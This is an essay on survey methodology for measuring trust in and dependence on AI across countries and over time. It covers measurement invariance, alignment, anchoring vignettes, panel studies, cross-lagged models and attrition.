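Tse and colleagues show that scalar invariance isn't always enough to compare averages when people choose from a few answer options. Many researchers believe it is, so they skip the last stage, strict invariance. With ordinary rating scales, scalar invariance is enough to compare the model's estimates, but comparing plain averages also requires strict invariance. With yes-or-no items, scalar invariance isn't enough even for the model's estimates. Suppose the average person falls just short of answering yes. If answers become more erratic, more people will say yes even though trust hasn't changed. The yes-or-no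 questions about feelings that Gallup adopted have this drawback.

To decide whether a stage passes, researchers check how much worse the model fits than at the stage before. Bratt (2025) explains in *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach* that the traditional chi-square test flags even trivial differences when samples are large. Most researchers therefore use fit indices instead. The comparative fit index (CFI) compares the model with one in which the items are unrelated, and equals 1 when the fit is perfect. The RMSEA measures the remaining misfit, adjusted for the model's complexity, and the SRMR measures the typical gap between the correlations in the data and those the model implies. Both equal 0 when the fit is perfect.

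Under a common rule, which Bratt takes from a 2007 paper by Chen, a stage fails if the CFI changes by more than 0.01 or the RMSEA by more than 0.015. These limits are conventions and vary between studies. *Potential of large language model-powered nudges*, a 2025 study of household water and energy saving, allowed a change of only 0.01 in each of the three indices. Studies with dozens of countries often allow two or three times as much at the metric stage.

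### When only some items fail

Scalar invariance often fails because of a few items. Suppose that a trust scale has three items, each with a loading of 0.8:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer in country A | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Average answer in country B | 3.4 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Two explanations fit the averages exactly. People in the two countries may trust AI equally, with item 1 having a higher intercept in B, or people in B may trust AI half a unit more, with items 2 and 3 having lower intercepts there.

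Researchers using the partial invariance approach choose between them by counting exceptions. They drop the equality constraint that worsens the fit most, refit the model, and repeat until the fit is acceptable. Here they would let item 1 differ, keep items 2 and 3 as anchors, and conclude that trust is equal. As *Approximate Measurement Invariance* explains, the method treats small differences as zero and leaves large ones unconstrained. It also assumes that the anchors work the same way in both countries, which the data can't prove.

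Researchers disagree about how much the anchors must have in common. *Racial Comparability in Authoritarianism Scales*, a 2026 comparison of Black and White Americans, found that scalar invariance failed in all four of its surveys and relied on four anchor items instead. It argues that only the anchors' loadings have to match, while their thresholds (the counterpart of intercepts for ordered answers) may differ. The example above suggests that at least one intercept must also match, because if all three may differ, any gap in trust between A and B fits the data.

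Dropping equalities one by one is impractical when there are many countries, since 12 items and 68 countries give 816 intercepts to check. The alignment method handles them all at once. The software first fits the same structure in every country but lets each have its own loadings and intercepts, which leaves the countries' average trait levels undetermined. It then searches for the averages and spreads that make the loadings and intercepts as similar as possible across countries. This doesn't change how well the model fits, because it only changes how much of the difference between countries is attributed to the trait and how much to the items. Finally, researchers count the loadings and intercepts that still differ noticeably. Asparouhov and Muthén, who developed the method, first suggested that up to 20% would usually be acceptable.

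Alignment assumes that most items work alike in most countries, and the result depends on what "as similar as possible" means. The usual rule favours a few large differences over many small ones, so in the example it would give equal trust, with item 1 as the exception. A rule that minimises squared differences would spread the difference across all three items and put trust in B about 0.17 units higher (the average gap of 0.13 divided by 0.8). Ignoring the problem and averaging the answers would give the same 0.17.

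### Trust in scientists in 68 countries

A global survey of trust in scientists provides a good test of these methods. Cologna and colleagues published the survey, of 69,534 people in 68 countries and regions, in 2025, and Yang and Ma (2026) reanalysed it in *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness*. Its 12 items measure how competent, honest, benevolent and open people think scientists are, with three items for each quality.

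| Stage | CFI | RMSEA | SRMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | 0.956 | 0.077 | 0.035 |
| Metric | 0.950 | 0.077 | 0.056 |
| Scalar | 0.921 | 0.090 | 0.068 |
| Strict | 0.870 | 0.106 | 0.074 |

Metric invariance met Yang and Ma's limits, but the SRMR rose by 0.021, which would fail the conservation study's stricter rule. Scalar invariance failed because the CFI fell by 0.029, nearly three times the limit, though the other two indices stayed within theirs. It failed again when Yang and Ma kept only the 24 countries where the basic model fitted best, so a few unusual countries can't explain the result.

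They then tried a partial invariance model, but it did not converge, meaning that the software found no stable solution. Alignment worked for benevolence and openness, but not for the other two qualities, so Yang and Ma dropped those and ranked the countries again. The ranking changed for 62 of the 68 countries. To find out why, they also calculated a score from the same two qualities without alignment:

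| Scores compared | Countries that changed rank | Median change | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four qualities and two aligned qualities | 62 | 3 places | 15 places |
| All four qualities and two unaligned qualities | 62 | 3 places | 15 places |
| Two unaligned and two aligned qualities | 36 | 1 place | 11 places |

Most of the reshuffling therefore came from dropping half the scale, and little from correcting for non-invariance. The original study also found that people with populist attitudes towards science trusted scientists less, but this link disappeared with the aligned scores. Unaligned scores based on the same two qualities gave a similar estimate of the link, so the choice of qualities again seems to matter more than the correction.

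This doesn't prove that the correction is unnecessary. Yang and Ma used the squared-difference rule, which gives the same answer as plain averages in the three-item example, so some of the agreement may come from the method. They chose that rule because it suits R², the index they used to judge whether alignment had worked. Their verdicts on the two dropped qualities are also shaky. Competence failed with survey weights but passed without them in the same 68 countries. For honesty, which they call integrity, one version with 37 countries gave an R² of about −62,000, when a successful alignment should give a value above 0.90. Fewer than 1% of the loadings differed noticeably, so this looks more like a calculation failure than a cultural difference.

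The broad order of countries barely changed (the rank correlation was 0.97). A similar survey of trust in AI could probably separate the most trusting countries from the least trusting, but the countries ranked 20th and 23rd may not differ in trust.

### When people change their own standards

The same equation applies over time, with years in place of countries. Suppose a survey asks people every year whether they depend on AI too much, and their true dependence rises by half a unit between 2027 and 2030. With a loading of 0.8, the average answer should rise by 0.4. But as heavy use becomes normal, people may reserve the word "dependent" for more extreme cases, which lowers the intercept. If the intercept falls by 0.4, the published trend will be flat.

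Items about behaviour may drift in the opposite direction. *Teaching Software Metrology* (2024) gives an example from research on depression, the statement that a child "cries easily". The item's meaning changes as children grow up, because a 19-year-old man who cries easily is more likely to be depressed than a six-year-old girl who does. Similarly, asking an AI before most decisions was probably a sign of unusual dependence in 2023. If employers build AI into all their software, many people will do this regardless of how dependent they are, and the item's intercept will rise.

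The AI that people judge can also change between survey waves. *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*, a 2020 experiment, compared how legitimate people found EU budget decisions under three arrangements, including one in which politicians alone decided. Metric and scalar invariance both failed across the three groups, though a partial invariance model fitted well. If items can work differently when people in one experiment judge different decision-makers, they may also do so between survey waves when the AI has changed.

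A scale that mixes self-judgements with reports of behaviour would probably fail the scalar test if the two kinds of answer changed differently, which would be a useful warning. A scale of self-judgements alone could pass, because its intercepts would all fall together. In the three-item example, if all three averages in country B were 3.4, the scalar model would fit perfectly and show trust half a unit higher there, whether or not the difference was real.

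Bratt found this blind spot in European Social Survey data on trust in people and in politics, covering 546,954 respondents in 39 countries over 11 rounds. In the round held during the pandemic, nine of 31 countries replaced interviewers with self-completed questionnaires. Reported trust in those countries was much lower in that round than before or after, probably because people felt less need to give a good impression. Yet the alignment method flagged fewer of the parameters for trust in people in that round (6.9%) than in the round before (7.6%) or after (11.4%).

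Anchoring vignettes can correct for shifts of this kind because they bring in a fixed point from outside the scale. Respondents rate themselves, then use the same scale to rate a few fictional people whose descriptions never change. For example, Carla looks up recipes with an AI. David drafts his letters with one and rewrites them. Elif asks one before every decision and does whatever it recommends. A respondent might rate how dependent each of them is, from 1 to 5, as follows:

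| | 2027 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Carla | 2 | 1 |
| David | 4 | 2 |
| Elif | 5 | 4 |
| Herself | 3 | 3 |

Her rating of herself didn't change, but she placed herself between Carla and David in 2027 and between David and Elif in 2030. Researchers turn this into a position from 1 (below Carla) to 7 (above Elif), with even numbers for ties. Her position rises from 3 to 5, an increase in dependence that her self-rating alone doesn't show.

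The method assumes that people judge the characters by the standard they apply to themselves, which fails if they are more lenient with themselves. It also assumes that everyone understands the characters the same way. If AI is much more reliable in 2030, respondents may imagine that Elif is following better advice, and they may rate her lower partly for that reason and partly because their standard has changed. A description can reduce the problem by stating how good the advice is and whether Elif could manage without it. The extra questions also take time, but asking them of a random part of the sample may be enough to estimate how far the standard has moved on average.

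### Delegating roles to AI in 35 countries

Shared answering habits could also affect comparisons of what people would let an AI do. In *Who lets AI take over?*, Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues (2026) analysed answers that 30,994 internet users in 35 countries gave in summer 2023. On average across countries, 75.7% would use an AI companion, 60.6% would talk to an AI about a minor mental health challenge, 49.8% would let an AI teach their child and 45.3% would let one diagnose them. After adjusting for gender, trust in online information and several psychological traits, the researchers still found a gap of nearly 30 percentage points between the most and least willing countries.

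They also tested whether a single trait, a general willingness to delegate, could explain all four answers. The model fitted well (CFI = 0.962), which shows that people who accept an AI in one role tend to accept it in others. But it pooled everyone's answers, so it doesn't show that the items have the same intercepts in Egypt, where willingness was very high, and France, where it was much lower. Agreeing with any of the four statements counts as willingness, so a national habit of agreeing would raise all four figures. Some of the gap is probably real, but the study can't show how much.

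Another problem is that the companion item was ambiguous. Respondents said whether they would use an AI companion "to support me in day-to-day tasks", which could mean an assistant that keeps a diary or something closer to a friend. Yankouskaya and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the figure. Lonelier and less lonely people differed by only 0.2 percentage points, which would make sense if many respondents had an assistant in mind. The order of the four roles therefore partly reflects how demanding each statement was.

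Yankouskaya and colleagues suggest that future surveys use the same short scenarios in every country. This would make it clearer what people are agreeing to, but wouldn't correct for a tendency to agree regardless of the question. To correct for that, surveys would also have to ask respondents to rate how willing fictional people are to delegate, as with anchoring vignettes.

### Scales for trust in AI and dependence on it

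Trust in AI may be more than one trait. For *The persuasive power of large language models*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) gave 403 Americans an 11-item trust scale about a chatbot introduced as either American or Chinese. The scale's theory distinguishes competence, integrity and benevolence, but answers about integrity and benevolence had a correlation of 0.97, so the researchers used two traits: trust in how well the AI functions and "human-like" trust in its intentions. The Chinese label lowered only human-like trust, a difference that a single score would have blurred. In a cross-national survey, people may also be thinking of assistants from different countries, so a gap in trust could come from the product's origin. All the participants were American, so the study can't show whether the scale works the same way elsewhere.

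A short scale can reach scalar invariance across countries. One with five questions about people's confidence in learning to use AI did so across 12 countries, but it did not measure trust or dependence.

Dependence scales have a longer history, which causes problems. In the 1990s the psychologist Kimberly Young adapted the diagnostic criteria for pathological gambling to internet use, and later researchers did much the same for social media and smartphones. Some of these scales have had large cross-national tests, such as Błachnio, Przepiórka and colleagues' *Measurement invariance of the Facebook intrusion questionnaire across 25 countries*. The newer AI scales often keep the language of addiction. For example, *Development and validation of the conversational AI dependence scale* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which covers Chinese college students, appeared in a journal's section on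 addictive behaviours. The AIDep-22 scale by Wu, Ni and colleagues combines emotional, functional and cognitive dependence with loss of control.

Addiction-style items may work poorly for AI. For example, as more jobs require AI, more people will agree that they feel uneasy without it, and the item's intercept will rise without any rise in compulsion.

Researchers don't agree on what these scales should measure. In *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use. Some defined dependence as addiction, some as compulsive use and some as over-reliance, and several gave no definition. When the reviewers regrouped the studies by what their questions measured, compulsive use was associated with depression and loneliness, while cognitive over-reliance was associated with academic stress, trust in AI and a decline in performance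 when the AI was unavailable. A high score on a scale that mixes the two could reflect either compulsive use or over-reliance.

The evidence also comes from a narrow group of people. Of the 37 studies, 17 were from China and 20 used college or university students. In *Measuring AI-Chatbot Emotional Dependence*, Wei, Chueng and Liu (2026) found that a five-item scale worked the same way across sexes and school stages among 5,855 participants, but we can infer little from this about whether it would do so across countries.

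Researchers are translating scales that measure dependence on AI. *Development and validation of the German version* (Liebherr, Yankouskaya and colleagues, 2026) describes a translation of the LLM-D12, a scale of dependency on language models. *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students* (Barrios, Torales and colleagues, 2026) reports a first evaluation of a Spanish chatbot-dependence scale. Validating a scale separately in each language can show that its items belong together in that language, but researchers have to analyse the German and Spanish answers together to show that a given score means the same in both.

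### Whether failed invariance rules out comparison

If researchers compared only countries that pass the scalar test, they would have few countries left. Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023) argue in *Non-invariance?* that this would be a mistake, because invariance can fail for purely arithmetical reasons. On a scale with fixed ends, answers have less room to vary when a country's average is near either end. For example, if 50% of people say yes to one item and 65% to another, the correlation between the two can be as high as 0.73. If the figures are 80% and 95%, it can't exceed 0.46, even if everyone understands both items perfectly. AI use is quickly approaching the top of many scales, so some tests may fail over time for this reason alone.

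In *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023) reply that factor models for ordered answers can deal with this problem. They also reject judging a scale by whether it correlates with other variables as theory predicts, because that check already assumes comparable answers. They are right about this, since adding 0.4 to everyone's answer in country B doesn't change any correlation within B. A trust scale could therefore predict chatbot use equally well in both countries and still give a false gap between them. In *Against the Mainstream*, Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023) answer with a mathematical proof of their arithmetical claim, but proving that invariance can fail harmlessly doesn't show that it does so in a given survey. *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias* (Fischer, Karl and colleagues, 2023) takes a middle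 position, agreeing that researchers shouldn't apply a single tool narrowly but not that expected associations should take priority over invariance tests.

The two sides also disagree about what a scale is. Welzel and colleagues see many scales as totals whose parts need not be correlated, like a count of alcohol units that adds up beer and wine. Meuleman and colleagues say that Welzel's group gives too little theoretical reason for this view. For AI, the answer probably depends on the measure. The number of tasks that someone hands to an AI is a total, and it doesn't matter whether people who use it for translation also use it for tax returns. The tests make more sense for trust, because trust is an attitude that should influence a person's answers to several questions.

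Robitzsch and Lüdtke (2023), in *Why full, partial, or approximate measurement invariance are not a prerequisite*, go further and argue that once invariance fails, there is no single correct definition of the difference between groups, and no good reason to prefer partial invariance to the alternatives. Suppose item 1 in the earlier example asks whether people would let an AI choose their medical treatment. If people in B really are more willing, a method that sets item 1 aside discards a real difference in trust.

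Using plain country averages instead of aligned scores often makes little difference in practice. Bratt found that the two had correlations of at least 0.98 in every round, although scalar invariance failed across countries. Scalar invariance held more often over time within a country, including in Germany, Italy and Sweden. The two methods agreed less in some cases, such as political trust in Belgium, where their correlation over time was only 0.79. Plain averages also generally made the results look more precise than they were. Both methods would miss a shift that affects all items, so agreement between them does not rule one out.

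A long-term study of AI should therefore publish comparisons even when scalar invariance fails, but calculate them in more than one way. In the three-item example, country B leads in trust by 0.17 units with plain averages, but has no lead with partial invariance. Readers who saw only the 0.17 figure could not tell that the whole lead came from one question.

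## Panels that re-interview the same people

Panels reduce some of the problems with comparing countries because they let researchers compare people with their own earlier answers. Someone who agrees with almost any statement probably did so last year too, so the habit largely cancels out when researchers measure how that person's answers changed. But a panel's first results can mislead, as researchers found when they followed some of the first families to get the internet at home.

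### HomeNet and the early internet

In 1995 and 1996, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave families in Pittsburgh a computer and internet access for a project called HomeNet. They surveyed family members just before the families went online and again in May 1997, and used software to record how much each person used the internet. *Internet paradox* (Kraut, Patterson and colleagues, 1998) reported the results for 169 people in 73 households. People who used the internet more had larger declines in family conversation and in the size of their social circles, and larger increases in loneliness and depression. This was a paradox because people used the internet mainly to communicate, which usually does them good.

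The researchers surveyed the families a third time in February 1998, when about half had been online for nearly three years. *Internet Paradox Revisited* (2002) reported that most of the harm had faded among the 208 people in the follow-up. *Internet Evolution and Social Impact* (Kiesler, Kraut and colleagues, 2001) reported that depressive symptoms had increased with use in the first period but decreased with use in the second. Loneliness no longer changed with use, and only stress still increased with it. Over the whole period, use had no overall effect on family conversation or social circles.

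Kiesler and colleagues think the internet had changed. The number of Americans with home access more than quadrupled between 1995 and 1998, so many of the participants' friends and relatives had probably come online, and new services such as instant messaging made it easier to reach them. The families had also started with unusually strong social ties, so they had more to lose from an activity that few people they knew could share. The participants may also have learned to use the internet better. Following one group over time can't separate this learning from changes in the internet, because both happened together.

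A second panel helped with that problem. In 1998 and 1999, the researchers surveyed 446 people three times over a year, all from households that had recently bought a computer or a television. People who used the internet more tended to do better. They gained larger social circles, more face-to-face contact and more trust in people, though also more stress and slightly less knowledge of local affairs. If inexperience had caused the early harm, people who came online in 1998 should have suffered it too. A change in the internet is therefore the more likely explanation, but the second sample had fewer teenagers and computer novices, so the two panels aren't fully comparable.

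The average also hid opposite results. Extraverts who used the internet more became less lonely, while introverts who used it more became lonelier.

A panel of people who started using chatbots in 2023 could mislead researchers in the same way. They used weaker systems than today's, and few of their colleagues or teachers had settled habits for working with AI. Any harm in their first year might fade, while skill atrophy could take five years to appear.

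Researchers can partly address this by adding new users to the panel every year. Suppose they recruit people who start using AI in 2027, 2028 and 2029. In 2029, they can compare users in their first and third years, who have the same AI available but different amounts of experience. They can also compare first-year users in 2027 with first-year users in 2029, who have the same amount of experience but different AI. Neither comparison removes differences between people who started early and people who waited, so the researchers would also need to know what each group was like before starting to use AI.

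### Loneliness and dependence among chatbot users

Folk and Dunn (2026) ran the largest of the year-long panels on AI companionship, reported in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* They surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia every four months for a year. According to *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026), 2,149 people, half of them British, completed at least one of the four surveys, and fewer than half completed all four. At each wave, participants said how often they had used chatbots for social purposes, such as regular conversation or advice on life decisions, and how emotionally isolated they had felt.

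Between 26% and 30% of participants used chatbots socially at each wave, and the average frequency didn't change significantly. A repeated cross-section would have shown little change. The panel showed that people who felt more isolated at one wave tended to use chatbots more four months later, and that people who increased their use tended to feel more isolated at the next wave.

When Folk and Dunn replaced the single question about isolation with a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use no longer significantly predicted a loss of connection. Chatbots may affect how lonely people feel before they affect their friendships, in which case the broader measure should fall later in a longer panel. The link from chatbot use to isolation may also be a chance result, since the analyses were exploratory and answers to a single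 question are noisy. The evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots is therefore stronger than the evidence that chatbots make them lonelier.

Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) measured dependence more directly in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*. They returned to 114 of the 149 American adults from a five-week experiment in summer 2024, in which some participants had used a chatbot daily for emotional and social conversations. These 114 answered surveys before the experiment, just after it and a year later.

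| | June 2024 | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated dependence on AI (5–20) | 6.01 | 6.33 | 6.87 |
| Positive attitudes to AI (1–5) | 3.84 | 3.90 | 3.65 |
| Negative attitudes to AI (1–5) | 3.45 | 3.54 | 3.17 |
| Motivation to use AI (1–4) | 2.13 | 2.36 | 2.17 |

Dependence rose while both positive and negative attitudes weakened. Perhaps AI had become ordinary to these people but harder to do without. A poll only about people's feelings toward AI would have missed the rise in dependence.

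The average was still close to the bottom of the scale, but only 41% of participants scored higher at the end than at the start. Because the average rise across everyone was 0.86, those participants' scores rose by at least 2.1 points on average (0.86 ÷ 0.41), and by more if anyone else's fell. The study had no group without access to the newer systems, so the later scores may also reflect how the assistants had changed by 2025.

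The trend a panel finds can depend on when its first wave takes place. Motivation fell by 0.19 points from August 2024 to August 2025, a statistically significant drop. But it had risen by 0.23 points during the experiment, so it barely changed over the full 14 months. Researchers who started a panel in August 2024 would have reported that people were losing interest in AI.

Panels can detect average changes with fewer people than fresh samples need. Participants' motivation scores at the first and last waves correlated at 0.73. With answers that stable, re-interviewing 114 people measures the average change about as precisely as interviewing two separate samples of 420 people each (114 divided by 1 − 0.73). The gain is smaller when answers are less stable, and re-interviewing doesn't make the 114 people representative.

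Suh and colleagues also found that people's reasons for using AI in August 2024 predicted problematic use a year later, meaning use that people struggle to control and that interferes with their lives. What people used AI for explained more of this link than how often they used it. People whose motivation was one standard deviation higher scored 0.58 standard deviations higher on emotional use, such as using AI to manage their feelings. People one standard deviation higher on emotional use, in turn, scored 0.55 higher on problematic use. Multiplying the two gives 0.32, about 60% of the total link. The same calculation for frequency gives 0.33 × 0.29 = 0.10, or 18%.

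This doesn't show that emotional use came before problematic use. Suh and colleagues measured emotional use, frequency and problematic use in the same final survey, and they had no earlier measure of problematic use, so they can't say whether it had increased. Only seven of the 114 people scored above the midpoint of the problematic use scale. One question on the scale, about turning to AI to relieve helplessness or anxiety, is close to the definition of emotional use, but the result held when the researchers removed that question.

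Frequency may also have been a poor predictor because the study measured it crudely. People reported how often they used their most-used platform, and the top option, "multiple times per day", didn't separate the heaviest users from the rest. Detailed logs might make frequency a better predictor, so it would be premature to drop it from a long-term study.

### How the cross-lagged model mixes two kinds of difference

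When two things go together, such as loneliness and chatbot use, researchers with panel data often try to find out which comes first. The usual tool is the cross-lagged panel model, which predicts each measure from both measures at the previous wave:

loneliness₂ = a × loneliness₁ + b × use₁ + error

use₂ = c × use₁ + d × loneliness₁ + error

The numbers 1 and 2 stand for the waves. The coefficients a and c show how stable each measure is, while b and d are the cross-lagged effects. If b is positive, then among people who were equally lonely at wave 1, those who used chatbots more were lonelier at wave 2. It is tempting to conclude that chatbots made them lonelier, but two people whose habits never change can produce the same result:

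| | Usual loneliness (0–10) | Evenings with a chatbot each week | Loneliness at wave 1 | Loneliness at wave 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farid | 7 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Greta | 3 | 1 | 5 | 3 |

Controlling for loneliness at one wave doesn't control for how lonely someone usually is. Farid and Greta were equally lonely at wave 1 only because Farid was having a good month and Greta a bad one. By wave 2, both were back to normal, so the model links Farid's heavier chatbot use to an increase in loneliness that the chatbot didn't cause.

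With many people, the false effect can be quite large. Suppose that half the variation in each measure comes from stable differences between people and half from random ups and downs. The stable parts have a correlation of 0.6, and neither measure affects the other. Loneliness at one wave will then have a correlation of 0.5 with loneliness at the next, and of 0.3 with chatbot use at either wave. The model gives

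b = (0.3 − 0.5 × 0.3) / (1 − 0.3²) = 0.16.

By the same calculation, d is 0.16 too. A researcher would report a vicious circle of loneliness and chatbot use where there is none.

Studies of AI report effects of this size. In *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, a three-wave study in China, the support students felt they got from chatbots predicted their later social anxiety, with a coefficient of 0.16 in both intervals. The paper calls this a prediction rather than an effect of chatbots, which is right because stable differences between students could produce the same coefficient.

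HomeNet's researchers were less cautious. In a Q&A published by the Markle Foundation, Kraut said that measuring people several times let the team rule out loneliness and depression as causes of internet use. The team's models controlled for earlier loneliness, but this doesn't solve the problem that Farid and Greta illustrate.

Hamaker, Kuiper and Grasman (2015), in *A critique of the cross-lagged panel model*, showed that the model can be wrong about whether an effect exists, which of two effects is stronger, and even whether an effect is positive or negative. They proposed a version that splits each answer into three parts:

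answer = average for that wave + person's stable difference from the average + deviation at that wave

The stable difference is called a random intercept. The new model then estimates cross-lagged effects between the deviations alone. It therefore measures within-person change, meaning whether people who use chatbots more than they usually do become lonelier than they usually are. Farid's five evenings a week are normal for him, so his deviation in use is zero and his return to his usual loneliness no longer raises the chatbot's estimated effect. The model needs at least three waves, because with two it can't distinguish a stable difference from a temporary one that happened to last.

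### Social media and teenagers' life satisfaction

The distinction changed an argument about teenagers and social media. Many studies had found that teenagers who use social media more are less satisfied with their lives, and parents and politicians often took this as evidence that social media was harmful. Orben, Dienlin and Przybylski tested this claim in *Social media's enduring effect on adolescent life satisfaction* (2019), using a British panel that surveyed 12,672 people aged 10 to 15 over eight yearly waves. Because results can depend on choices such as how to handle missing answers, they ran 2,268 versions of the analysis and reported the median result.

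| | Median result |
|---|---|
| Correlation between people's social media use and life satisfaction | −0.13 |
| Using more than usual → later life satisfaction | −0.05 |
| Being more satisfied than usual → later social media use | −0.02 |

The first figure compares different teenagers. The second means that when teenagers used social media one standard deviation more than usual, their life satisfaction was 0.05 standard deviations lower a year later. Orben and colleagues called both within-person effects trivial in size. In the versions that followed the best statistical practice, more than half the effects weren't statistically significant.

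A tiny average effect can hide a large effect on a few people. If one teenager in ten lost half a standard deviation of life satisfaction and the rest lost nothing, the average effect would be −0.05 standard deviations. Orben and colleagues found slightly more consistent effects among girls, but warned that the difference between girls and boys was uncertain. Orben, Przybylski and colleagues later found distinct age windows in which teenagers seemed more sensitive to social media (*Windows of developmental sensitivity to social media*, 2022). A study of AI use that reports only one average could similarly miss harm to schoolchildren who are still learning to write.

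Measurement may also have weakened the link. Teenagers estimated their own hours, which people do badly. In HomeNet's second panel, self-reported internet use correlated with logged sessions at only 0.55 in one wave and 0.42 in the next. Errors of this kind usually make an effect look smaller than it is. The British question also gave Bebo, Facebook and Myspace as examples, and these can't have meant the same thing to a 12-year-old in 2016 as in 2009.

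Researchers still use the plain cross-lagged model. *Examination of the temporal sequence between social media use and well-being* applied it to a panel of adults and concluded that life satisfaction predicted later social media use more strongly than the reverse. An increase of one unit in life satisfaction was associated with 7 minutes and 37 seconds less social media use a day, and an extra hour of social media use with a fall of 0.002 units in life satisfaction. These numbers are in different units, so their sizes can't be compared directly. Measuring use in minutes rather than hours would make the first coefficient 60 times as large and the second 60 times as small, even though people's behaviour would be the same. Researchers have to put both measures on a common scale before they can say which direction is stronger.

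### Panels outside English-speaking countries

Some of the longest panels on AI come from Finland. *A four-wave longitudinal study on attitudes toward the use of AI* (2025) followed 1,226 people from 2021 to 2024, so it includes answers from before ChatGPT, which most studies lack. It covered attitudes to AI in 12 areas, including medicine, dating and political decisions. The researchers separated people's average levels from their deviations at each wave, much as the random-intercept model does. People who generally felt more connected when using technology were more positive about AI, and individuals were also more positive when they felt more connected than usual.

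Koivula, Oksanen and colleagues (2026), in *Political Trust and Attitudes Toward AI*, surveyed 8,806 people in six European countries in three waves. People with more political trust, especially in the EU, had more positive and fewer negative attitudes to AI. This link came mostly from stable differences between people, so it doesn't show that someone who loses trust in the EU will become more negative about AI.

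The European Social Survey's CRONOS-3 panel has wider coverage, with five waves in 11 countries in 2024 and 2025. It includes countries that English-language panels leave out, such as Hungary, Czechia and Portugal. In results published by CESSDA (2026), a consortium of data archives, the share of people who use AI at least several times a month for tasks such as writing ranges from about 17% in Hungary to 31% in Austria. These figures compare countries but don't yet show how individuals' use changes over time.

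Researchers can use smaller panels to find out why answers change. *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art* (2025) gave Chinese digital painters the same survey every year from 2021, followed by a 45-to-60-minute interview about the past year. The survey used 0-to-10 scales to pick up gradual shifts. If a painter's rating of AI as a creative tool rises, the interviewer can ask whether the painter's opinion has changed or the painter is now thinking of a different tool.

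Evidence from China on distress partly agrees with Folk and Dunn's. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review, describes a study of Chinese adolescents in which anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence didn't predict worse mental health. Both studies found clearer evidence that distress predicts later AI use than that AI use predicts later distress.

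These panels measure attitudes, moods and self-reported use, but hardly any track people's abilities. Suh and colleagues cite one exception, Ehsan and colleagues' year-long study of cancer specialists, in which better immediate performance with AI could hide a gradual loss of expertise and independent judgment.

### Why within-person change doesn't prove cause

The random-intercept model removes the influence of anything about a person that stays the same, such as a lifelong tendency to feel lonely, but not of things that change. If Farid loses his job, he may spend more evenings with a chatbot this month and feel lonelier four months later because he still has no work. Since his use rose before his loneliness, this would appear in the model as evidence that chatbots cause loneliness. *A comparison of different approaches for estimating cross-lagged effects* (2022) explains that such models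 adjust only for unmeasured causes that are constant over time, and rely on assumptions about the form of the data to do so.

Researchers can ask about the changes they expect to matter. Folk and Dunn recorded events such as moving house, breaking up and becoming a parent, and found that none predicted more chatbot use, so these events are unlikely to explain their results. But no questionnaire can list everything that might make someone lonely, and it could miss a marriage that slowly gets worse.

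The time between waves also affects which changes a panel can detect. Suppose that an evening with a chatbot changes someone's mood and half of the change wears off every month. An effect of 0.20 after one month would be 0.025 after four months and close to zero after a year, so a yearly panel would miss it. Studies with short intervals can miss slow changes. *How generative AI becomes embedded in design learning* surveyed Chinese design students on 14 teaching days and found that using AI more than usual on one day predicted more confidence in their abilities on the next. A study that short would not detect a decline in skill over several years, which could occur even if confidence rose from day to day.

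For skill atrophy, separating stable differences from deviations can hide the very effect that researchers are looking for. Suppose that Hana uses AI for all her writing from 2027 to 2030, while Idris never does:

| Unaided writing score | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hana | 70 | 67 | 64 | 61 |
| Idris | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

Neither person ever uses AI much more or less than usual, so they contribute almost nothing to the estimated effect of using it more than usual. Yet Hana has lost nine points. To detect a decline like hers, researchers have to estimate each person's trend and compare the trends of steady heavy users with those of steady light users. But this again compares different people, and Hana may have lost practice because she moved to a job with less writing.

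Methodologists disagree about which risk is worse. Lucas (2023), in *Why the Cross-Lagged Panel Model Is Almost Never the Right Choice*, argues for models that account for stable traits, while *Against the ubiquity of the random intercept cross-lagged panel model* replies that researchers shouldn't use the random-intercept version by default. Defenders of the older model point out that many psychological theories are about lasting differences between people, as Hamaker (2023) acknowledges in *The Within-Between Dispute in Cross-Lagged Panel Research and How to Move Forward*. They have a point about slow effects like Hana's, but the older model would still mix the effects of AI with those of whatever else sets heavy users apart.

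Rohrer and Murayama (2023) recommend that researchers define exactly what they want to estimate before choosing a study design and model. For example, researchers might ask whether an extra hour with AI this month would lower Hana's score next month, or what she would score in 2030 if she had written without AI since 2027. A random-intercept model can help answer the first question if nothing else changes along with her use. To answer the second, researchers need someone like Hana who went without AI for reasons unrelated to her writing. A panel can't provide that comparison unless chance or some outside event decides who gets the AI.

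## Dropout from panels and answers written by AI

A panel can measure change only in people who keep answering, and that group usually shrinks with every wave. If heavy AI users leave sooner than others, reliance on AI will seem to fall even when nobody's habits have changed. Researchers now also have to ask who is answering, because some participants let an AI answer for them and some accounts don't belong to a real person.

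### How dropout distorts a trend

Suppose a panel starts with 1,000 people, of whom 200 are heavy AI users. Nobody's use changes, but heavy users are less likely to come back:

| | First wave | Share who return | Second wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 200 | 50% | 100 |
| Everyone else | 800 | 80% | 640 |
| Heavy users as a share of the panel | 20% | – | 13.5% |

Attrition, the loss of panel members between waves, accounts for the whole drop. Researchers can correct for it by weighting each person who returns by one divided by their group's return rate. Each returning heavy user counts as two people (1 ÷ 0.5) and everyone else who returns counts as 1.25 (1 ÷ 0.8), which brings the share of heavy users back to 20% (200 of 1,000).

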